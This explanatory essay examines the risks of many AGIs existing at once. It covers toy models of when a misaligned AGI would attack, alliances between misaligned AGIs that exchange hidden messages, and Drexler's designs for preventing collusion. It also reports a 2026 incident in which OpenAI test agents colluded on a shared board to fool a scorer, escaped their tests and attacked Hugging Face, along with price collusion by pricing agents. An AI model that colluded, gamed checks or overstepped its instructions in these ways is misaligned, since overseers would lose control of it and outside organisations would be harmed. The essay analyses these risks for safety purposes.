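Developers also lose less by coming second if there are several AGIs. A developer that expects the winner to rule the world has a strong reason to skip safety tests. That reason is weaker if coming second means losing a few months of sales, although commercial competition still puts developers under pressure.

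A third hope is that well-aligned AGIs could contain a rogue one. Every society includes some people who would harm others for gain, and most societies cope because everyone else outnumbers them. Aligned AGIs could similarly watch for attacks, repair the damage and help people find and shut down the computers the rogue was using. But unlike a human criminal, a rogue AGI could make 10,000 copies of itself overnight, so it might not stay outnumbered for long.

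Rivals also make it costly for a hostile AGI to wait. It would like to delay a takeover until it was sure of success, but more competitors for control may appear in the meantime. A very simple model treats them all as equally strong:

overall chance of ending up in control = chance of defeating people ÷ number of competing AGIs

Suppose an AGI starts with no competitors and a 1% chance of defeating people, and that this chance doubles every year. If the number of AGIs grows by half each year, waiting one year raises its overall chance from 1% to 1.33%. If the number triples, waiting lowers it to 0.67%, so the AGI's best choice is to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail. People might then learn of the danger from failed attacks while AGIs were still fairly weak. But the model assumes that every AGI wants sole control, and even a failed attack could kill many people.

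People might also be able to choose a side. They couldn't defeat a superintelligent AGI themselves, but if two evenly matched ones came into conflict, people could decide which one won by using whatever they still controlled, such as power stations and chip factories. Small states sometimes influence large ones in this way by joining coalitions. It would be hard to know which AGI to help, since both would probably claim to be on people's side.

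Evans and colleagues propose that governments deliberately build checks by running AI systems designed around values such as transparency and due process. These would check the systems used by companies and by other branches of government, and companies' systems would check the government's in return. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI could decide whether another government system's risk assessments met constitutional standards. Without such systems, they warn, the US financial regulator will be sending business school graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading systems that collude. They compare their principle, "Power must check power", to the reasoning of the founders of the United States.

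When AI agents check one another, it matters which agent fills each role. Some researchers think this matters less than whether the agent can do the job, and they compare the arrangement to a courtroom with a judge, lawyers and a jury. But a judge is expected to step aside when a relative is on trial. Similarly, if an AI auditor ran on the same model as the hiring algorithm it was checking, it could miss the bias it was looking for. AI models used to judge other models already tend to favour those whose mistakes resemble their own. An audit also achieves nothing unless someone can make the company act on it.

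### A calculation with five systems

A small calculation shows when having several AGIs helps. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probability. A single AGI with the same odds would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe.

First, suppose the five fail independently. If one bad system is enough for catastrophe, people are safe only if all five are well aligned:

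risk = 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If catastrophe requires at least three bad systems, the risk is the chance that exactly three, exactly four or all five are bad. There are ten ways to choose three systems from five, and five ways to choose four:

risk = (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%

Now suppose that either all five systems are bad or none is, perhaps because their developers all used a training method that might be faulty. The risk is then 10%, however many bad systems it takes to cause harm.

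The truth could lie between these extremes. If there is a 50% chance that the systems share one fate and a 50% chance that they fail independently, the risk is the average of the two results:

one bad system is enough: (0.5 × 40.95%) + (0.5 × 10%) ≈ 25%

three are needed: (0.5 × 0.86%) + (0.5 × 10%) ≈ 5.4%

| Bad systems needed for catastrophe | Independent failures | 50% chance of a shared fate | Certain shared fate |
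|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Two | 8.1% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

Five AGIs could therefore be about four times as dangerous as one, or less than a tenth as dangerous. If it takes two bad systems to cause a catastrophe, five AGIs are only slightly safer than one. How much safer several AGIs are than one depends on how independent they are and how much damage one or two bad ones can do. That damage depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

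If three are needed, shared failures account for 5 of the remaining 5.4 percentage points of danger, so making independent failures rarer would barely help. Developers would reduce the danger more by making their systems fail for different reasons. The similar mistakes of today's models suggest that this won't happen by itself.

Spreading out ownership isn't enough either. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one owner to dominate the rest. But if the parties all ran copies of the same model, there would still be a high chance that their systems would succeed or fail together.

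The philosophers who modelled the race between attack and defence favour several AGIs even when the odds of alignment are much worse. In their example, each AGI has only a 10% chance of being aligned. A single AGI would then be safe 10% of the time, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. With five independent AGIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41%, by the same calculation as before.

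However, if people need three aligned systems out of five to protect them, their chance of being protected falls to 0.9%, and a single AGI is the better gamble. When most AGIs are misaligned, having several helps only if a minority of aligned ones can keep people safe. The philosophers also acknowledge that people could be casualties of a long war between AGIs, which might make a single AGI preferable.

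One critic doubted that such a mixture would occur and expected, much as Evan Hubinger did, that nearly all AGIs would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned. Either outcome would be close to the last column of the table, where the number of systems makes no difference.

Making AGIs more varied also has drawbacks. Developers might need a different alignment method for each design, which could raise the chance that any one system is bad. Encouraging more companies to build AGI would also make it harder for people to agree not to build a dangerous kind.

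### The balance of attack and defence in 2026

The evidence from cyberattacks is mixed, and we can't infer from it whether the attacker or the defender would win between two AGIs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the defences of Hugging Face, a technology company, but didn't destroy it. Defenders can also use strong models to find weaknesses, as the record number of serious software flaws that organisations disclosed in June shows.

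Defence requires installing fixes as well as finding flaws. Suppose a company publishes a fix that a hospital needs 30 days to test and install. An attacker that takes five days to work out the flaw from the fix then has 25 days to exploit it. If AI made the attacker ten times faster while the hospital's procedures stayed the same, the attacker would have 29.5 days. Faster AI therefore doesn't help a defender much if people do the slow steps.

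In the long run, defenders could rely more on software with fewer flaws. seL4, a small operating-system core, has been mathematically proven to keep the programs running on it separate. Each program gets access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. Autonomous vehicles that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Most existing software has no such proof, and replacing it would take years. For now, AI attackers probably have the advantage against organisations that are slow to install fixes, but well-funded defenders may be able to match the attackers.

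There is much less public evidence about biological attacks, partly because nobody can run a realistic test of one. Defenders have some advantages over an attacker, who has to work in secret. They can work openly, share results and use AI systems that may be almost as capable as the attacker's. They might also find a treatment faster than the attacker made and released the pathogen.

Other considerations favour attack. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, but a vaccine has to be made and delivered to billions of people. In January 2020, researchers designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, yet the United States didn't authorise one until December. AI could shorten the design work without much speeding up trials, manufacturing and delivery, which took up most of that time. Stockpiles of protective equipment and early detection would probably help more than designing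 vaccines faster.

Biological attack also differs from cyberattack because a pathogen can't infect software. A rogue AGI would therefore have less to fear from its own weapon than a human attacker would. Other AGIs would have a reason to stop the attack only if they cared about people or still depended on them.

A defensive advantage would protect rogue AGIs as well as aligned ones. If every AGI could protect itself perfectly, aligned AGIs couldn't remove a rogue. People would then need strong defences for themselves, hospitals and power grids, and would also need to keep the ability to cut off a rogue's electricity and computers. They might lose that ability if the rogue had its own power supply and robots to maintain it.

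### Would misaligned AGIs ally against people?

The calculation so far treats each AGI as acting alone. Misaligned AGIs with different aims might instead cooperate, because people threaten all of them. An AGI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips and one that wanted to fill it with pencils would eventually conflict, but both would want to avoid being switched off.

Suppose each AGI values control of the world at 100 and being switched off at 0. They plan to overthrow people together and then fight for control, with equal chances of winning:

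value of the alliance to each = chance that the takeover succeeds × 0.5 × 100

If the takeover has an 80% chance of success, the alliance is worth 40 to each AGI, and neither would accept a reward worth 15 for exposing the plot. If good security cut the chance of success to 20%, the alliance would be worth only 10, and the reward would be enough. People can therefore partly influence whether an alliance forms, through their defences and the reward they offer an informer. But the reward works only if the AGI believes people will keep their promise and people can tell a true report from a false one.

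AGIs allied against people would also have reason to distrust each other. Each might gain by attacking first once people were defeated, and a weaker one would expect to fall further behind if it waited. Even versions of the same system could be rivals if a developer changed its goals in an update. This distrust could break up the alliance early, but it would not help people if the alliance lasted until they were defeated.

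Those who expect an alliance often argue that AGIs could negotiate with one another much better than with people. They might inspect one another's code to check whether a promise was sincere, or exchange messages hidden in ordinary text without people detecting them. They might also predict one another's decisions well enough to cooperate without communicating. None of this is certain, and inspecting code may reveal little if neither people nor AGIs can identify a trained network's aims.

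A less exotic version of the argument relies only on how often the parties talk. Suppose a tribe tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but their diplomats meet constantly and understand each other's hints. By the time the tribe has made an offer to one power, the other has learned of it and offered its rival something better. AGIs could exchange thousands of proposals in the time a human committee takes to arrange its first meeting.

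People would have a better chance if some of the AGIs were at least partly aligned. Systems that cared about people would share a goal, so they might cooperate more easily than misaligned systems united only by fear. But misaligned systems might share a goal too. If thousands of agents were copies of one model that was hiding its real aims, they would have little reason to betray one another, even if they worked for competing firms.

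Others argue that misaligned AGIs needn't fight people. War is usually more wasteful than a deal, and people with very different aims trade under shared laws. This is plausible while people still have something to offer and can punish those who break the rules. It becomes less reassuring if AGIs can do everything people can and law enforcement no longer deters them.

### Drexler's reply and its limits

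Eric Drexler thinks people have been too quick to assume that AI systems will collude. He made the case in the report that introduced his services model, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), where he recalls that Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He treats collusion as something that designers can make easier or harder:

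| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| only a few systems have to take part | many have to take part |
| it works even when some refuse | one refusal can ruin it |
| the systems have similar histories and aims | they have different histories and opposed aims |
| any two can communicate | information flows through a few restricted channels |
| they interact repeatedly and see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little |
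| they all know that these conditions hold | they lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are practical and often useful anyway. A company that wants good answers will ask several different systems to propose them and several others to look for faults. Any one critic could expose a deception. The critics don't need to remember earlier cases, and the company can limit what it tells each one.

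Suppose each critic has an 80% chance of going along with a deception. If ten critics decide independently and a single objection is enough to expose it, the deception succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If they are copies that all decide the same way, it succeeds 80% of the time. Drexler's method can therefore get fairly trustworthy answers from untrustworthy systems, but only if their decisions are independent.

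He wants to use such groups for much more than answering questions. Competing AI systems would propose plans, and people would choose among them with advice from others. Specialised agents would carry out the work in small steps, and separate systems would monitor budgets, progress and compliance with the rules.

Critics answered that if 20 systems were much more intelligent than their designers, they could see that they would all do better by cooperating. Each could estimate what the others would do and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to cooperate too. The designers would be relying on a setup that the systems understood better than the designers did. Even a system that never saw the others might work out that they existed.

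This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a system can know that an agreement would be useful without knowing which agreement the others have in mind. If ten systems all had to give the same false answer, and there were a hundred plausible ones, they would need some way to settle on one. But very similar systems might settle on the same answer without communicating, just as language models asked for a metaphor about time often choose a river, so diversity among the systems matters here too.

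Other objections are more practical. Copies of one model may cooperate by default. Language models learn from much of the same text, so designers can't easily keep general knowledge from them. Companies also want to connect their agents to the internet. A single large model may also give better answers than a collection of different smaller ones, making the safer design less attractive.

Drexler replied that he claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would reliably prevent collusion, so these examples of arrangements that would fail don't refute him. He would count all copies of a model as one source of information. Designers could also keep the copies from sharing a clock, so that they couldn't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerun a saved copy under many different conditions to see whether it ever showed signs of colluding.

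Drexler's logic is sound, but a safe design has to be good enough that developers use it. One critic thought a less careful developer would build a more integrated system first. Even a reader convinced by his case thought it required large groups and careful design, and expected two very capable AIs debating each other to collude.

Having more AGIs can also make it easier for some of them to conspire. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup. A large conspiracy is fragile if every member has to stay silent, as in an audit, but less fragile if the plotters need only a critical mass. If three misaligned systems are enough for a catastrophe, a would-be plotter has many more potential partners in a population of 100 than in a population of five.

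Drexler's argument is much stronger inside one organisation than for AGIs at large. A developer can choose which systems act as critics, restrict their communication and keep them from learning about one another. By contrast, AGIs from a few leading companies would be few in number, trained in similar ways and connected to the internet, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. They could also learn these facts from the news. To apply Drexler's method to them, rival companies would have to agree on which systems could communicate and what each could know, and find a way to enforce the agreement.

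## Dangers that arise between AGIs

A conspiracy requires AGIs that want to defeat people. But several AGIs could also do serious harm when none of them wants to, because of the way they interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these harms by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | What happens instead |
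|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents get in each other's way |
| Conflict | Partly different | Cooperation | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Often partly opposed | Competition | They cooperate at someone else's expense |

Developers mostly test their systems one at a time, and such tests can easily miss all of these failures.

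### Agents that fail to cooperate

Two agents can fail to coordinate even if each follows its own rules. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. They then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

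The clash was built into the experiment, so the failure rate is little guide to how often systems would fail on real roads. But the experiment shows that a system could pass every test in its own country and still be dangerous alongside one that had passed different tests. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, except where they have no time to communicate.

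Better communication helps less in a conflict, because each agent may gain by taking more than its share. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, they can fish forever. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the agents empty the lake in the second month. Each has then caught 25 tonnes, less than it would have caught by the third month at 10 tonnes a month.

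Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 benchmark called GovSim, in which language models shared a lake or a pasture, or jointly managed industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another 2024 experiment, models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated towards war to some degree, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. Current models may do better at both, but greater ability alone doesn't remove the incentive to take more.

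### Collusion over prices

In markets, people want the agents to compete. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing sellers. The rise appeared only where both sellers used the software, according to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this kind of result autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without being designed to collude.

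Earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training before this happened, but language models need only a short instruction. In Lee's experiment, four models each ran a simulated company and had to maximise its long-run profit. Each round, they received the prices from up to 20 earlier rounds, along with their own sales and profits, and set a new price. They couldn't send messages, and their instructions mentioned neither cooperation nor undercutting.

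Each product cost 1.00 to make. Companies that each looked after their own interests would settle at a price of about 1.33, while a single owner of all four would charge 2.05. Lee measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the companies captured:

collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is about 0.08 per company per round and monopoly profit about 0.20, so an average profit of 0.14 would give a score of 50%.

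The companies can keep prices high without an agreement. If three charge 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth makes 0.34 that round instead of 0.20. If the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it then makes 0.08 a round. Undercutting gains it 0.14 once and loses it 0.12 in every later round, so it is a mistake for any company that cares about the next two rounds. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly treats patience as the central condition for silent collusion.

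Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four companies used the same model, the results were:

| Model | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

GPT's score isn't a sign of healthy competition. Its prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away.

Mixing models from different developers did little to reduce collusion. Of the seven mixed markets, only the one with a different model in every company was significantly less collusive than the average unmixed market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than unmixed markets of the same models. Gemini opened with the highest price, and the others charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to new price cuts only about one time in five, so it raised prices for everyone and earned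 less than Claude or DeepSeek.

This limits the hope that variety among AGIs would make collusion harder. Variety helps in an audit because a single objection can expose a deception, but a company that refuses to raise its prices does not expose any collusion and may profit from its rivals' higher prices.

Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. Some prices could also have been high because the models failed to try lower ones, as other economists have suggested of earlier pricing algorithms, though customers would pay too much either way. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but instructing the models not to collude did not.

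### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in those experiments ran rival companies, but those in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 all worked for OpenAI. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents assigned them started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed one another and set up a shared message board.

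OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 later joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

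Nobody had put an agent in charge, but one became an important coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks, to give the others information. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

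The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, but the agents went to great lengths to get around it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

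This case fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion, which includes agents that share a goal and cooperate when they shouldn't. Most of the conditions that Drexler thinks make collusion easier were present: the agents had similar training, a common aim and a way to communicate, and the attack could go ahead even if some refused to join. The case shows that a developer can't treat hundreds of its own agents as independent safeguards.

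It tells us much less about rival AGIs. These agents had nothing to lose from one another's success, while AGIs working for competing companies could have good reasons to withhold information or expose a plot. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later said that researchers lack good ways to understand and oversee what groups of agents are doing.

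Other developers' models have also attacked outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists company disclosures that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, Google's into three and Meta's into one. Separately trained models may therefore share a tendency to overstep their instructions. Faulty tests could be another common cause, since Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access. None of these disclosures describes models from different developers working together.

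### Races between developers

Competition can lead developers to take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Suppose two developers are trying to build the first AGI, and each can be careful or fast. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time, and two similar ones have equal chances. Building the first AGI safely is worth 100, while coming second or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing:

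value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of being first × 100

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 47.5 | 17 |
| Fast developer | 68 | 37.5 |

Each developer gains by being fast, whatever its rival does. But if both are fast, each gets 37.5 instead of the 47.5 it would get if both were careful, and the risk of catastrophe is five times as high. If coming second were worth 80, being careful would be the better choice in both columns.

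In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development for everyone.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a list in which the critic Nathan Calvin includes the change among his reasons for doubting the company. The table shows why a company might make such a change. If the rival is fast, a developer that becomes careful on its own falls from 37.5 to 17 and reduces the risk of catastrophe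 only from 25% to 15%. The change also shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when competition makes it hard to keep.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators similar access to what employees have, having democratic governments and companies manage the pace of AI together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. These pledges didn't replace the one Anthropic had dropped, because allowing inspection isn't a promise to stop. They could still make a later agreement possible, since a developer is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

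OpenAI announced its first four outside assessors on November 16, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their access. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

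Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. On November 30, Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks.

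Anthropic did slow down, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This is some evidence against the doubts that Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, after the company called for a coordinated slowdown in June. But the delay is short, and Anthropic chose its length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he wants laws that limit its speed.

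Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. This could change the numbers in the table by making caution more profitable. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the method therefore also encourages a race to superintelligence.

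Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, instead of case-by-case decisions. The November delay doesn't meet that standard. The delay helps most if rivals slow down in response, but nothing obliges them to.

### When every system obeys its owner

Competition could also harm people more slowly, even if every AI did what its owner wanted. In his 2021 essay "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like", the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies buying AI tools to advise their managers, then letting the tools take over the managers' jobs. The most automated of these companies grow fastest and trade increasingly with one another, forming a network Critch calls a production web. Like a patchwork AGI, it has no single designer and no off switch.

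The web of automated companies produces more and more goods, many of them for one another, until nobody understands it well enough to redirect it. People hesitate to shut it down because they depend on what it makes. It eventually uses up resources they need to survive, such as drinking water. Critch argues that making one company more cautious wouldn't prevent this, because a less cautious competitor would take its place.

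Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained this replacement as a form of evolution in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). Selection needs only variation, a way for traits to persist, and differences in how well the variants spread. Suppose some business agents ask a person before they make large decisions and others don't, and the second kind grows 5% faster each month:

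ratio of unsupervised to supervised agents = starting ratio × 1.05ⁿ, after n months

Unsupervised agents that start as 1% of all agents grow to half of the total in just under eight years, even if none of them aims to spread. With a 20% advantage, this takes only about two years.

Selection doesn't have to favour harmful traits, though. People have bred dogs to be obedient, and customers could likewise prefer AIs that are easy to control. A law that required supervision for large decisions could remove the advantage in the example. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where a dangerous trait benefits the buyer and harms other people.

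In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions serve people at all. Votes and purchases are part of the answer, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work, institutions could stop depending on people without anyone changing the law. It might happen like this:

1. A shop owner lets an AI handle purchasing and hiring because competitors with similar systems are taking her customers. It follows her instructions exactly.
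2. The AI hires fewer people and buys more from other automated companies. Across the economy, wages become a smaller share of income.
3. The government gets most of its taxes from those companies. Strikes no longer cost it much, so it has less reason to listen to workers.
4. Officials use AI to draft rules, and voters use it to understand them. Both find it harder to judge a policy without the systems that the policy is supposed to govern.
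5. The shop owner can still overrule her AI, but she no longer understands its decisions well. Whenever she overrules it, she risks losing money to owners who leave theirs alone.

People can lose influence in this way even while they get richer. Suppose households buy 70% of what an economy produces and automated companies buy the rest. If household spending grows by 1% a year and the companies' spending by 20%, after ten years households will spend about 10% more, but their share will have fallen to 29%. Producers would then have much less reason to cater to households.

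The main reply is that the slow loss of influence is far from inevitable, because law and ownership can still protect people. Retired people do little paid work, yet they keep their homes, pensions and votes. Dividends can replace wages for people who own shares in the automated companies, and a government can tax those companies to support everyone else. However, retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and the law that protects them relies on human judges and police. If machines enforced the law, people's property would be safe only as long as those who controlled the machines respected it. People who owned no shares would also depend on taxes that company owners might resist.

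In discussion of Critch's essay, Paul Christiano also replied that an AI that truly served its owner would warn her if the economy was becoming dangerous and help her do something about it. If it kept increasing production against her interests, it would be misaligned. This is a good objection to the final stage of Critch's story, since no owner wants to run out of drinking water. It is weaker against the earlier stages, where each owner still gains by automating a little more and would need the others to agree to stop. AI negotiators could make such an agreement easier to reach, but some owners might still do better by staying out.

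A slow process also gives people time to notice and respond. They could track the share of income that goes to wages, or how often owners and officials overrule their AI systems and whether those decisions stand. A falling wage share wouldn't by itself show that people were losing control, because broad ownership could make up for it. It would be more worrying if voters repeatedly voted for a change of course and nothing changed.

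## How software-only and embodied AGI differ in risk

Institutions can stop depending on human workers only if machines do physical work as well as office work. A software-only AGI would still need people to repair its power stations and make its chips, while an embodied AGI might eventually manage without them. The two forms also differ in how fast they can spread, how easily people can stop them and what their mistakes cost:

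| | Software-only AGI | Embodied AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of copying | Minutes, if enough chips are free | The model copies just as fast, but each body needs parts, a factory and delivery |
| Reach | Anything on a network, anywhere | Only where its machines can go, including places with no network |
| Shutdown | Operators can switch off a data centre, but other copies may be running elsewhere | A worker can stop a robot by hand, though it may fall or drop its load |
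| Repair | One corrected model can replace every copy | New software spreads as easily, but faulty parts need fixing robot by robot |
| Direct physical harm | Only through people or machines that it influences | A robot can crush, cut or burn someone |
| Visibility | Low, because its work looks like any other computing | High, because robots and factories are hard to hide |
| Cost of a mistake | Often reversible from a backup, but can spread worldwide in seconds | Usually confined to one place, but injuries can be permanent |
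| Dependence on people | High | Falls as robots take over physical work |

Software-only AGI could be copied much faster than embodied AGI. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). At that rate, building 10,000 more bodies would take over seven months, while a company with enough spare chips could start 10,000 more copies of a model in an afternoon.

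A software-only AGI could also take over existing drones and robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. An AGI that hijacked these machines would be embodied for as long as it controlled them. But most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which can't maintain the power stations it would rely on. Hijacked machines could therefore make a software-only AGI more dangerous long before they made it independent of people.

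### What AI still needs people for

Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a definition of that independence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She calls a group of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The AIs would have to repair power lines, generators and the buildings that house their chips just to stay switched on. They could run more copies of themselves for a while by making their software more efficient. After that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations.

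Some people regard capable robots as a threshold for losing control of AI, because without them an AI depends on people for the physical work that keeps it running. If it wiped out humanity, it would soon shut down too, so even a badly misaligned AI would have a reason to keep people alive. People would also keep some power over it, because they could refuse to do the work. Enough capable robots would remove both protections. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that the robot economy would have to grow about as large as today's world economy, which would be difficult to hide.

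In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about how far away self-sufficient AI is. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

Timothy Lee's doubts are partly about robot hands, but he puts as much weight on repairs, because a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production if everyone in the industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks.

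Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. Her reply is fairly convincing for the big chip factories, but less so for the many small suppliers they rely on, where automation would earn much less. She expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work.

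### Whether persuasion, payment or force would be enough

An AGI without robots could still get physical work done by persuading, paying or coercing people. Cotra accepts that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, and that they might control the world while still depending on human labour. Many of the workers wouldn't have to know they were helping an AGI, since a technician who repairs a generator for an ordinary company can't easily tell who ultimately benefits.

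Timothy Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

The strength of the objection depends on how many people the AI would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but suggests that a few thousand might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. Timothy Lee disagrees because the remaining jobs would be spread around the world. If the AI needed a metal from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be at that mine.

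Suppose one person in 10,000 would knowingly work for a hostile AI. That is about 800,000 people worldwide. If the AI needed only a few thousand workers, it could rely on these volunteers or on a small group of captives. If it needed tens of millions, it would have far too few volunteers and would need something like a government, with police and supplies, to control its workers. A general strike could still defeat it.

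Full automation by robots is a real threshold for human extinction, because an AI needs people until machines can do all the necessary work. It is a much less reliable threshold for losing control. Each job that robots take over reduces the number of people an AI would have to win over, so the danger rises well before the last job is automated. An AI's need for human labour also protects people only if they are willing to withdraw that labour, which would be hard if hospitals and food supplies relied on the same AI.

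### How fast robots could multiply

If robots could build robots, the change from a few thousand useful machines to billions might be quick. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, divide it into three stages:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems manage companies and tell workers what to do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, and that better management could make firms about three times as productive.
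2. **Autonomous replicators.** Robots run the factories, and the factories make more robots and more factories.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Tiny machines build things with atomic precision and can copy themselves much faster than a factory can.

Their estimate for the second stage starts from how quickly factories and machines produce goods worth as much as themselves:

doubling time ≈ value of factories and machines ÷ (value they add each year × share reinvested)

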